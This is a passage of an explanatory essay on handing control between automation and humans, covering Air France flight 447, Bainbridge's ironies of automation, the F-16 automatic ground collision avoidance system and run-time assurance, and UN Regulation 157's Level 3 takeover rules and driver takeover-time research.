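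He may also have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. The rushing air was loud, and the airframe was shaking. Pilots learn that shaking can come from either a stall or excessive speed, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. He reduced thrust shortly before the continuous warning began, and almost a minute into it he said he had the impression that they were going fast. After that, he mixed the remedies for a stall with those for excessive speed.

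The procedure for this fault was to switch off the autopilot, flight directors and automatic thrust, set a memorised nose angle and thrust, and then look up exact values in a table. An aircraft at a known angle and thrust flies at a roughly known speed, so pilots can manage without the airspeed display. Neither co-pilot called for the procedure. Air France required the memorised steps only if the fault "dangerously affected" the flight, and crews had practised them near the ground, where the danger is more obvious.

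In its conclusions, the BEA says such procedures are based on the assumption that the crew will first control the flight path and then identify the fault, which leads them to the right page of the manual. If the crew loses both abilities at once, it has no fallback of its own.

### Crews that kept control

Other crews had met the same fault. The BEA examined 13 cases with recorded data in which airspeed readings became unreliable in cruise on an A330 or its sister aircraft, the A340. In all 13, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to alternate law. The longest continuous loss of valid speed readings lasted three minutes and 20 seconds. Every aircraft stayed within its limits, and altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet, apart from some deliberate descents.

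The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had applied the procedure, and four had not recognised the fault. The stall warning sounded in nine cases. In a wider set of crew statements, many pilots called the warning surprising and tended to think it inconsistent with the situation. The 13 crews mostly kept the nose where it had been, or descended. Flight 447's crew also missed the procedure and discounted the first warning, but unlike the others, they held a steep climb.

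One earlier flight came closer to disaster. In November 2003, both pilots of an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time they pushed the nose down hard. The altitude varied by less than 600 feet. Flight 447's crew first reacted in much the same way but did not act on the stall warning.

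Before the accident, the good outcomes had reassured Airbus and the regulators. Airlines reported 16 such incidents to Airbus between February 2005 and March 2009, nine of them in 2008. Airbus classed the failure as "major", two steps below catastrophic, reasoning that crews had a procedure and training for it. On 30 March 2009, EASA confirmed this classification and declined to require new probes. Air France and Airbus had decided to replace the probes anyway, and the first aircraft received its new ones on 30 May, two days before the accident.

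Sixteen safe outcomes are weaker evidence than they seem, because even if one such handover in ten ended in a crash, 16 in a row would still end safely nearly one time in five. The crews had also succeeded without using the procedure that justified the classification, so their success did not show that the procedure worked.

In these cases, roughly 3 percent of handovers ended in the loss of the aircraft. The 13 flights and a second group of 17, for which the BEA had crew statements, have two flights in common, so together they cover 28. Adding flight 447 gives one loss in 29 handovers. The true rate is probably lower, because crews who had no trouble were less likely to report the event, and investigators looked for comparable cases only after the crash.

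Even a much lower rate would be a problem for the classification. The FAA's scale allows a major failure to be 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one. If a fault occurs as often as the major class allows, crews can fail to handle it at most once in 10,000 times without exceeding the catastrophic limit. One failure in 1,000 would exceed that limit by a factor of 10, and one in 29 by a factor of about 340. The fault may have occurred less often than the class allows, but 16 or even 28 incidents are too few to show that crews are as reliable as the classification requires.

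### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described this kind of handover a generation earlier, writing mainly about industrial plants but with some examples from flight decks. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and people often get little support in doing them. The two main ones are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

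Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. The fine judgement of how much to move a control, and when, fades first. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few smooth actions, but a former expert who has spent years only watching may, like a novice, make it swing back and forth around the target. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Yet a takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

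Taking over from automation also requires knowledge. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so they tend to forget what they learned only in a classroom. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills.

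Finally, the person needs to understand the current situation, which takes time. Operators of manual plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A pilot or driver may have to take over within seconds, and then decides with very little information.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard, because even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, that person has no good way to check its decisions as it makes them.

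Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. When a failure leaves a little time, operators can gain more by using responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking. When people would be too slow, the response should be automatic, as it is in recovery systems that act without the pilot. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

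### Lost skill, or poor training and design?

Much of this fits flight 447. The pilot flying moved the stick almost from one stop to the other, and the BEA, based on its simulation, attributes the rolling that followed to his inputs. In the previous 30 days he had logged 61 hours but only one landing and two take-offs, which suggests that long-haul pilots spend little of their time flying by hand. The captain had nearly 11,000 hours and was probably the most capable pilot on board, but he returned to a cockpit full of alarms without having seen how the emergency began. He had no time to form the mental picture of the situation that Bainbridge describes.

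Neither co-pilot, however, had ever trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the aircraft responds differently and the margin before a stall is small, so "lost skill" doesn't quite describe their problem. They were closer to the successors Bainbridge warned about, who never acquire the skill, than to her experts whose skill has faded. Her argument also doesn't explain why 28 other crews, who presumably had much the same habits and training, kept control. It gives a reason to expect more failures among unpractised people, but no way to predict which of them will fail.

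Many people reply that the accident shows bad training and bad cockpit design, and that automation itself was not to blame. They disagree with Bainbridge mainly over how much improved training and displays can achieve. The evidence of bad training and design is strong, but she could accept all of it, since she proposed such improvements herself.

The case supports Bainbridge's caution about training. Both co-pilots had practised the unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous six months. But they knew the fault was coming, the exercise took place at low altitude, and it produced none of the many messages displayed during the accident flight. The BEA concluded that airspeed can fail in too many ways for pilots to rehearse them all, and that a scenario they expect cannot startle them. Bainbridge had recommended teaching general strategies for this reason. Pilots trained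 to hold the nose angle and thrust near their known cruising values would have been able to handle most versions of the fault, whether or not they had identified it.

Some easier design changes might have helped. The computers had the information to display a message identifying the failed speeds, which might have led the crew to the procedure during the first 46 seconds. If the flight directors had stayed off until a pilot restored them, they would not have given the crew a misleading cue. But the stall warning sounded correctly and continuously for 54 seconds with no visible effect on the crew. Pilots who have heard it only in a planned demonstration may not believe it when it sounds in cruise, and a better display can only partly make up for that.

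The BEA recommended that EASA require regular practice in flying by hand near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. It asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, which the pilots of flight 447 could not see. It also questioned whether flight directors should reappear automatically, and suggested that a stall warning that never switches off might be better. Finally, it called for research into high-altitude clouds and for new probe certification tests based on that research, because most of the reported probe failures had happened in conditions the existing tests did not cover.

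The European Union and the United States have since required airline pilots to train in recovering from stalls and other upsets. Airbus has also developed backup speed displays that work without the pitot probes, so crews still have a speed reading if the probes ice over.

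## Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Unlike the autopilot on flight 447, which handed control to the pilots, the fallback in many of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters takes control from the pilot. It does this when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then flies the aircraft clear and gives control back.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned him about his altitude, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering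 the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### How the system chooses its moment

Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop it. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. It does not intervene while that path clears the mapped terrain by a safety margin. As soon as the path reaches the margin, the autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

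The F-16 version has only this one recovery manoeuvre. Engineers can verify a single fixed manoeuvre in advance, and it takes little computing power, though a computer could in principle work out a better escape for each situation. Pilots also learn to fly this manoeuvre themselves, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity made them think well of the system.

### Why preventing collisions came third

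The designers ranked their requirements, and preventing collisions came last.

| Priority | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Do no harm | No activation during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at a very high angle of attack, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery. |
| 2. Do not interfere | No activation during landing. The pilot can choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, or switch the system off. |
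| 3. Prevent collisions | Recover when the predicted path meets the terrain plus its margin, and stop as soon as the aircraft is clear. |

The first priority exists because a powerful automatic manoeuvre could be dangerous at the wrong time. If the navigation system failed and gave a false attitude, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

The second priority also protects lives, though less directly, because the system can't save anyone if pilots turn it off. During development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to do that. Civil aviation has had this problem with ground-proximity warnings. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), an FAA-sponsored study, found that operators often ignore or disable collision avoidance systems that produce too many nuisance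 alerts.

Pilots so rarely need saving that they would judge the system mostly by its mistakes. Suppose, using invented rates, that a pilot needs saving once in 100,000 flight hours and the system activates needlessly once in 1,000 hours. Over a 3,000-hour career, a pilot would experience about three needless activations and have about a 3 percent chance of needing to be saved.

To define a nuisance activation, the designers needed to know when pilots would pull up on their own. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and started to recover when they reached the limit of their comfort. For each recovery, the engineers measured the *time available*, which is how much longer the pilot could have waited before the aircraft just scraped the ground. They chose 1.5 seconds as the threshold. If Auto GCAS activates with less time than that left, an alert pilot would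 already have acted, so the activation does not count as a nuisance.

### The record

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had counted 11 pilots saved in F-16s and one in an F-22 by 2022, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. The Air Force Safety Center counted three saves in F-22s.

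The counts differ because counting a save means judging what would otherwise have happened. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. The Safety Center counted it because he was disoriented and had not noticed he was descending. The F-22 also has a simpler version of the system, which enforces a minimum altitude set by the pilot and does not follow the terrain, and Lockheed Martin lacked the data for its usual analysis.

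Earlier accident figures make the count of eleven F-16 pilots saved in just under eight years plausible. According to *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012), the Air Force had 34 F-16 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. That is 2.6 crashes a year. The system saved about 1.4 pilots a year, and even in 2022 only about two-thirds of F-16s had it.

AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of such crashes. The saves alone cannot confirm that figure, because calculating a success rate also requires the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. The system is designed not to activate in some conditions, so it cannot prevent every crash. For example, it may not activate when a pilot gets too slow near the ground.

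### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of *run-time assurance*, in which a simple, trusted mechanism supervises a complex controller while it operates. An early form is the *Simplex architecture*. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper and credit the computer scientist Lui Sha with applying the architecture to aerospace in 2001, under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity".

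The complex controller normally runs the system, and nobody has to prove it safe. A monitor checks the controller or the whole system for signs of danger and, when necessary, switches control to a backup simple enough to verify. The complex controller can be a neural network or, in principle, a software agent. In Auto GCAS it is the pilot, whom the standards organisation ASTM classes as an "unassured function" in F3269, its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

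The method is attractive because engineers can replace the complex controller without repeating the whole safety proof. But the monitor and backup must then meet the assurance standard that would otherwise apply to the complex controller. ASTM also tells designers not to use the method to make up for a badly designed controller.

An aircraft's monitor has to switch to the backup before a bad result occurs, while the backup can still reach a safe state from the aircraft's current position and speed. Sorting a list is easier because the check can come afterwards. A fast but unproven program sorts the list, and a checker confirms that the result is in order and that nothing is missing. If the check fails, a slower, proven program sorts the original list again, and the only loss is time.

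Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no rule from the smaller set that is safe. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. A state is safe only if the backup, starting from there, can keep the vehicle within its limits indefinitely. An aircraft recovery that clears one ridge but leads into a second does not meet this condition. In 2018, Uber's self-driving test cars also delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms, but Uber had not ensured that braking would still work after the delay.

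### The last moment in numbers

Suppose an F-16 is sinking at 600 feet a second towards flat ground, and rolling upright takes one second (both figures are invented). A 5 g pull, less the 1 g that gravity takes back, then accelerates the aircraft upwards at 4 g, or about 129 feet per second squared. The height it needs is

*H* = *wt* + *w*² ÷ 2*a* = 600 × 1 + 600² ÷ (2 × 129) ≈ 2,000 feet

where *w* is the rate of sinking, *t* the time the roll takes and *a* the upward acceleration.

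If the recovery starts at 2,100 feet, the aircraft clears the ground by 100 feet. If it starts at 1,900 feet, the aircraft crashes, even though it was undamaged when the recovery began. Under the 1.5-second criterion, any activation above 2,900 feet would be a nuisance. The system therefore has to act between 2,900 and 2,000 feet, a band the aircraft crosses in 1.5 seconds. A real recovery from a steep dive needs more than 2,000 feet, because the wings' lift at first points partly forwards.

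How late a backup can act depends on how hard it can maneuver as well as on the danger. Civil autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. At 2 g, the net upward acceleration is only 1 g, and the same recovery would need about 6,200 feet. Light aircraft rarely sink that fast, but a gentler backup always has to act earlier, which makes nuisance activations more likely. LeClair and colleagues found a partial remedy in early civil flight tests. A system that can choose among several escape paths seems to need less g than engineers had thought.

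### Learned controllers and the X-62A

Run-time assurance appeals to people who want neural networks to fly aircraft, because engineers can rarely prove what a large network will do. The US Air Force tests neural-network controllers on the X-62A, a modified F-16. An AI agent flew missile-evasion manoeuvres on it in tests that Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI* (2026). AIAA's *Lockheed Martin Achieves AI-Powered Fighter Intercepts in Historic Flight Tests* (2026) reports that by August an agent had also intercepted a live target using data from an onboard sensor.

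Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a form of run-time assurance on the same aircraft in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, blends two sets of commands where Auto GCAS switches between them:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command

The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees. The computer predicts where that turn would take the aircraft and finds the smallest safety margin *h* along the way. It sets *λ* = e^(−*βh*), where *β* is a constant the designers choose. The pilot flies normally when the margin is large and *λ* is close to zero, but *λ* rises to one as the margin shrinks to zero, giving the backup full control.

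Over five flights and 14 tests, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace. It exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g because its real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the simplified model. Guardrails began to intervene rather far from the altitude floor. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Stronger intervention would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

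The pilot being supervised in these flights was human. The mathematical guarantee does not depend on who or what gives the commands, so a pilot told to break the limits is a fair substitute for a faulty neural network. But a learned controller might push against the limits in ways a pilot would not think of.

The backup can also be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with a check during operation. In this kind of design, the backup computes an escape path and the monitor tests it. If the backup can't find a new safe path, the aircraft can follow the last one that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though they sometimes gave unsafe commands.

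### When the monitor is wrong

The main objection to run-time assurance is that the monitor, its sensors and its map can be wrong. In the example above, suppose the sensors report a sink rate of 540 feet a second when the true rate is 600. The computer then calculates that the recovery needs about 1,670 feet, when it needs 2,000. Without a margin of at least 330 feet, the aircraft hits the ground. A map that shows the terrain 330 feet too low has the same effect. The proof covers only a model of the system, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

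The monitor's software can also have faults. LeClair and colleagues report on 53 test sorties of a civil version. The system produced few nuisance activations and avoided the terrain in re-creations of real crashes, but the tests exposed critical deficiencies in its software.

Designers can add margin, which causes more nuisance activations, or compare measurements to catch bad data. They can also make the system switch itself off when its data may be unreliable. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, an automatic system should inhibit itself if it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude. But this can remove protection when it is needed, as on flight 447, where a rule meant to prevent false alarms turned off the stall warning during a stall.

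Switching off Auto GCAS is usually reasonable in the F-16, because the pilot is nearly always flying competently and the aircraft only returns to the way F-16s flew before they had the system. But if nobody trusts the controller, switching off the monitor removes the only reason for letting it fly. ASTM therefore requires designers to use such a system only where a working monitor and a working backup are both available. Nagarajan and colleagues add that where either is missing, designers must supply it or forbid operation there.

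One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with an automatic system as its first backup and the human pilot as its second. The pilot may have to take over just after both automatic systems have failed, with as little preparation as the crew of flight 447 had.

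## Handing control back to the driver at Level 3

When the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 disconnected, the pilots had to fly the plane manually right away. A Level 3 car lets its driver look away from the road, so after issuing a request to intervene, it has to keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over, and stop by itself if the driver doesn't.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets the main international rules for Level 3 cars. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic, which in practice means motorways. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and its treaty record lists 57 parties (United Nations, 2020).

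### From the request to the stop

The regulation separates planned events from unplanned ones. A planned event is known in advance, such as leaving the motorway at a particular exit. The car must issue a takeover request early enough that it can still stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings, and the car must issue a request as soon as it detects one. It must do the same if it detects a fault that keeps it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

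| Time since the request began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and shuts off films and other entertainment on its built-in screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and adds something the driver can feel, such as a vibration or a short jab of the brakes |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre and turns on the hazard lights |
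| About 14 seconds at 60 km/h, or 19 seconds at 130 km/h | Comes to a halt, if it started the manoeuvre at 10 seconds and braked at the normal limit |

Until the manoeuvre begins, the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, such as when something blocks the road. During the manoeuvre it should brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, about 40 percent of the acceleration of gravity. This is firm braking, but it gives the traffic behind more time to react than an emergency stop would. A car that waits ten seconds at 130 km/h and then brakes at this rate covers about 520 metres between the request and the halt, so it has to issue the request for a planned exit at least that far ahead. At 60 km/h the distance is about 200 metres.

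After the car halts, the system switches itself off, and the car stays where it is until somebody drives it. The driver can't use the automation again until they restart the car.

This timetable does not apply to emergencies. If a collision is imminent, the car must immediately brake or swerve as hard as necessary, whether or not it has asked the driver to take over. After a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power or a brake fault, it may start the minimal risk manoeuvre without waiting ten seconds. A car in this condition may no longer meet all the regulation's requirements, and is required only to try to make a safe handover possible.

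### Checking that somebody is there

A request to intervene only works if the driver is awake and in the driver's seat. The car must therefore issue one if the driver is out of the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also keep checking that the driver is *available*, based on at least two separate signs within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or a touch on a control that only the driver can reach. Without these signs, the car gives a warning, and if the warning has no effect for 15 seconds, it must issue a request to intervene.

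Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after giving both signs. The car may take 30 seconds to detect this and warn the driver for another 15. It must then wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to stop, so 55 seconds can pass. At 130 km/h, it travels about two kilometres in that time. The car is still driving itself normally, so the danger is small unless something else goes wrong within that minute.

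A driver absorbed in a film can still count as available, because they blink and move. At the handover, the United Nations rules also require the car to check that the driver is attentive. If a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, the car gives up control only after confirming that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors, or has their head turned mainly toward the driving task. A driver can also take control by steering, braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. The force needed to override the steering varies with how attentive the driver appears to be.

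These checks are stricter than a sensor that only detects hands on the wheel, but they still can't show whether a person looking at the road has understood what is happening there.

### What the amendments changed

The original regulation allowed these systems only up to 60 km/h, so they were useful mainly in traffic jams. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a record of the amendments, the rules expanded in June 2022 to cover goods vehicles. In January 2023 the maximum speed rose to 130 km/h, and the rules began to allow lane changes.

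The two changes in 2023 are linked, because stopping in the lane is far more dangerous on a free-flowing motorway than in a traffic jam. The regulation therefore permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car must normally wait three seconds after starting the manoeuvre before it begins to change lanes, and it must use its indicators instead of its hazard lights while it moves across. It must stop where it reduces risk most under the circumstances, which can still be its own lane rather than the shoulder.

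A supplement adopted in 2025, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), tightened the rules for ordinary lane changes by limiting them to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of a vehicle approaching from behind. The UN forum responsible for these rules adopted two broader regulations on automated driving in June 2026, according to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

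### Two seconds to react, 40 to settle

Most experiments measure *takeover time*, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An input commonly counts as deliberate if it reaches two degrees of steering or a tenth of the brake pedal's travel, because smaller inputs may be accidental or may only steady the car.

In 2013, Gold, Damböck and colleagues used this threshold in *Take over!* to compare warnings of five and seven seconds. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway, and told them the system was flawless and needed no watching. After about 14 minutes, while the driver was busy with a visual task on a screen, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a crash in the lane. At that moment the takeover request sounded, five seconds from impact for half the drivers and seven for the rest. The analysis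 left out four drivers who had noticed the crash in a way that changed their reactions. A separate group of 13 people drove the same route manually.

| Warning | First braking, on average | First steering, on average | Peak acceleration after automation | Peak acceleration when driving by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2.1 s | 2.3 s | 6.8 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
| 7 seconds | 3.1 s | 3.7 s | 5.7 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

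Everyone in the table reacted before the time ran out, but the accelerations suggest that five seconds is not enough. Drivers coming out of automation braked and swerved two to three times as hard as those who had been driving all along. Three people in the five-second group stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority of those who moved into the middle lane checked their blind spot. The lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues note that another vehicle there could have led to a collision.

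The longer warning gave drivers more time to decide and to carry out the manoeuvre. But even with seven seconds, they accelerated harder than manual drivers with five, although they had more time left when they began to act. Lack of time was therefore not the only problem. The manual drivers already knew what the traffic around them was doing. The groups were small, and the difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence of the harm from having been away from the task than of the benefit of two extra seconds.

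Steering takes much longer to settle. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 37 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. In both cases, drivers made few steering corrections for the first ten seconds or so, then a burst of exaggerated ones, and their steering became steady only after 35 to 40 seconds. At the simulator's target speed of 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 1.2 kilometres in 40 seconds.

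These drivers had already taken part in two earlier studies of the same system, so they were more practised than most new owners would be. However, "steady" here means that the measurements had stopped changing, and the experiment does not show how many crashes the unsteady period would cause. A driver can wander a little within a lane for half a minute without hitting anything, but this is dangerous if something demanding happens in that time, and a car often issues a request because something demanding lies ahead.

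Drivers did worse in the drive where the automation handed back control in response to inattention. Their eyes kept wandering for up to 40 seconds after they took over, while their gaze was steadier when they could predict the switch. This is a problem for driver monitoring in general, because a system that hands over control when drivers stop paying attention does so when they are least ready to take it. Regulation No. 157 also requires the car to request a takeover when the driver seems unavailable, but the car keeps driving and can stop if the driver does not take over.

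The experiments are consistent with each other if a takeover consists of several steps that take different amounts of time. Moving the hands to the wheel is close to a reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites studies in which the time people needed to get physically ready hardly changed between situations. The first deliberate action takes two or three seconds in an urgent case, and its timing depends more on the situation. Merat's drivers in Leeds needed more than half a minute to regain steady control and settle their gaze. The ten seconds in the UN rules are long enough for most people to act, but much shorter than the time those drivers needed to settle.

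### Why an average hides the slow drivers

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the broadest collection of takeover times. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants and includes 520 average times, one for each group and condition. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

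They also compared conditions within the same studies, which gives better evidence of what causes the differences.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver is holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Driver's eyes were closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
| More time available | 1.35 s longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
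| Request uses sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 s shorter |

The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration rest on five or fewer studies each. In the third row, drivers with more time take longer to take over because they use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. Takeover time therefore reflects how rushed a driver feels as well as how fast the driver can respond, so a long time is not always a bad sign.

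The same caution applies to a well-known result from Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). They asked 26 drivers to take over in normal motorway traffic with no time pressure, sometimes while reading a newspaper and sometimes while watching the system. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Reading made them slower and their times more variable. The slowest could perhaps have taken over within ten seconds if an alarm had been sounding, but the result shows how widely people differ when nobody hurries them. Stanton asked designers to accommodate the whole range instead of the average.

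In this example with invented numbers, 1,000 drivers receive a request to take over. Of these, 900 take over after three seconds, 80 after eight and 20 after 15, for an average of 3.64 seconds. An engineer who doubles the average to be safe allows 7.3 seconds, which is still too short for one driver in ten.

| Time allowed | Take over in time | Too late | Average among those in time |
|---|---|---|---|
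| 20 seconds | 1,000 | 0 | 3.64 s |
| 10 seconds | 980 | 20 | 3.41 s |
| 7 seconds | 900 | 100 | 3.00 s |

The last column improves as more drivers run out of time, because the calculation leaves them out. Zhang and colleagues warn that this happens in real studies. When a simulated crash ends the trial, a participant who never reacts has no takeover time, so the published average is too low. Real drivers would hurry when they had less time, so fewer than 100 would be late in the last row. But an engineer still can't tell from an average alone how many drivers will be late.

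Average takeover times carry some information about slow drivers, because Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a higher average also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. But they consider their data unsuitable for setting a safe time limit, because crashes come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Caution is also needed because, of the 129 studies, only five used a real car and most had the same people take over repeatedly, which makes those people faster than someone facing the first request in months.

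Data from real roads can mislead in the opposite direction. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. People testing automated cars are supposed to watch the road the whole time, though not all do, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a customer who has been watching a film would take over.

### Whether more time would help

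The obvious remedy is to ask the driver to take over earlier. In the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended time between request and hazard ranges from five to 15 seconds. On average it exceeds the takeover time by six seconds, a margin more than twice as long as the takeover. The driver needs this margin to carry out the manoeuvre after first touching the wheel or brake.

The same review finds that results get worse again if the warning comes very early. Drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm because the road ahead still looks normal. The review proposes that the car predict how long the particular driver will need in the situation, add a margin, and time its request accordingly.

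That is feasible for planned events, because the exit is known minutes in advance. For unplanned ones, the car can issue a request only after detecting the problem. Fifteen seconds at 130 km/h is about 540 metres, which is a long distance for a sensor to recognise an obstacle, though messages from other vehicles could extend the range. The prediction is also likely to be least reliable for the drivers who matter most. Steering and pedal sensors already measure physical readiness well, but Liang and colleagues class methods for judging a driver's mental state as still emerging. A driver who is watching the road but thinking about something else may therefore respond more slowly than predicted.

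### The defence of Level 3

In most experiments on takeover times, a driver who was too slow crashed, whereas under Regulation No. 157 the car stops if the driver doesn't respond in time. Defenders of Level 3 can point to this difference when critics cite takeover times, as they often do, as proof that it can't be safe. The regulation also requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed it is allowed to drive. In the scenario that Gold and colleagues used, the car would have had to brake for the wreck without the driver's help.

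This works well for slow drivers. The design does not depend on every driver reacting within ten seconds, and if a driver sleeps through the request, the car stops instead of crashing. Here the regulation follows Bainbridge's advice to automate the response where people would be too slow.

The stop has its own risks. If 2 percent of drivers are late, as in the invented example, a fleet that issues a million requests a year will begin 20,000 minimal risk manoeuvres. Most will probably be short because the driver takes over. But a driver who takes over 15 seconds after the request does so five seconds into the manoeuvre. A car that was travelling at 130 km/h will have slowed to about 58, and the driver has to bring it back up to speed among much faster traffic. The most dangerous case is an unconscious driver whose car has stopped in a motorway lane, since nobody inside can move it.

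The ten seconds allowed for a takeover give less protection to a driver who responds quickly but badly. Suppose someone grabs the wheel after two seconds, looks ahead and starts to swerve. This passes the car's attention test, so the automation switches off and the remaining time no longer helps. The driver would have been safer ignoring the request for a while. Such hasty takeovers appear to be common, because people in the experiments acted within two or three seconds and controlled the car poorly when they did.

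To reduce this danger, the regulation requires automatic emergency braking to stay on. It also allows the car to fade out its steering support gradually, so that the driver gets used to the wheel, and to weaken or block a driver input that it predicts will cause an imminent collision. None of these measures gives the driver a better picture of the traffic. A calmer request might, if it included the time available and a prompt to look before steering. Practice should also help, because people were much faster the second time, but drivers get less of it as Level 3 systems improve.

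Field data could settle much of this. The United Nations rules require every approved car to record interactions between the driver and the system. The most useful figure would be the collision rate in the first minute after a takeover, compared with the rate in ordinary driving on the same roads. Even complete data on takeover times would not answer the question.

### Mercedes and BMW

Mercedes-Benz was the first manufacturer to gain approval under the regulation, in December 2021. It began selling its system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022 for the S-Class and the electric EQS. Drive Pilot worked on motorways in daylight at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes added a lidar to the cameras and radar, and duplicated the steering, the brakes and the power supply so the car could still stop if one failed. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request within ten seconds, the car brakes to a halt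 with its hazard lights on, then places an emergency call and unlocks the doors for rescuers. An update in early 2025 raised the limit to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane, behind another vehicle.

BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, a 6,000-euro option for the 7 Series in Germany. It also works only up to 60 km/h, but drivers can use it in the dark.

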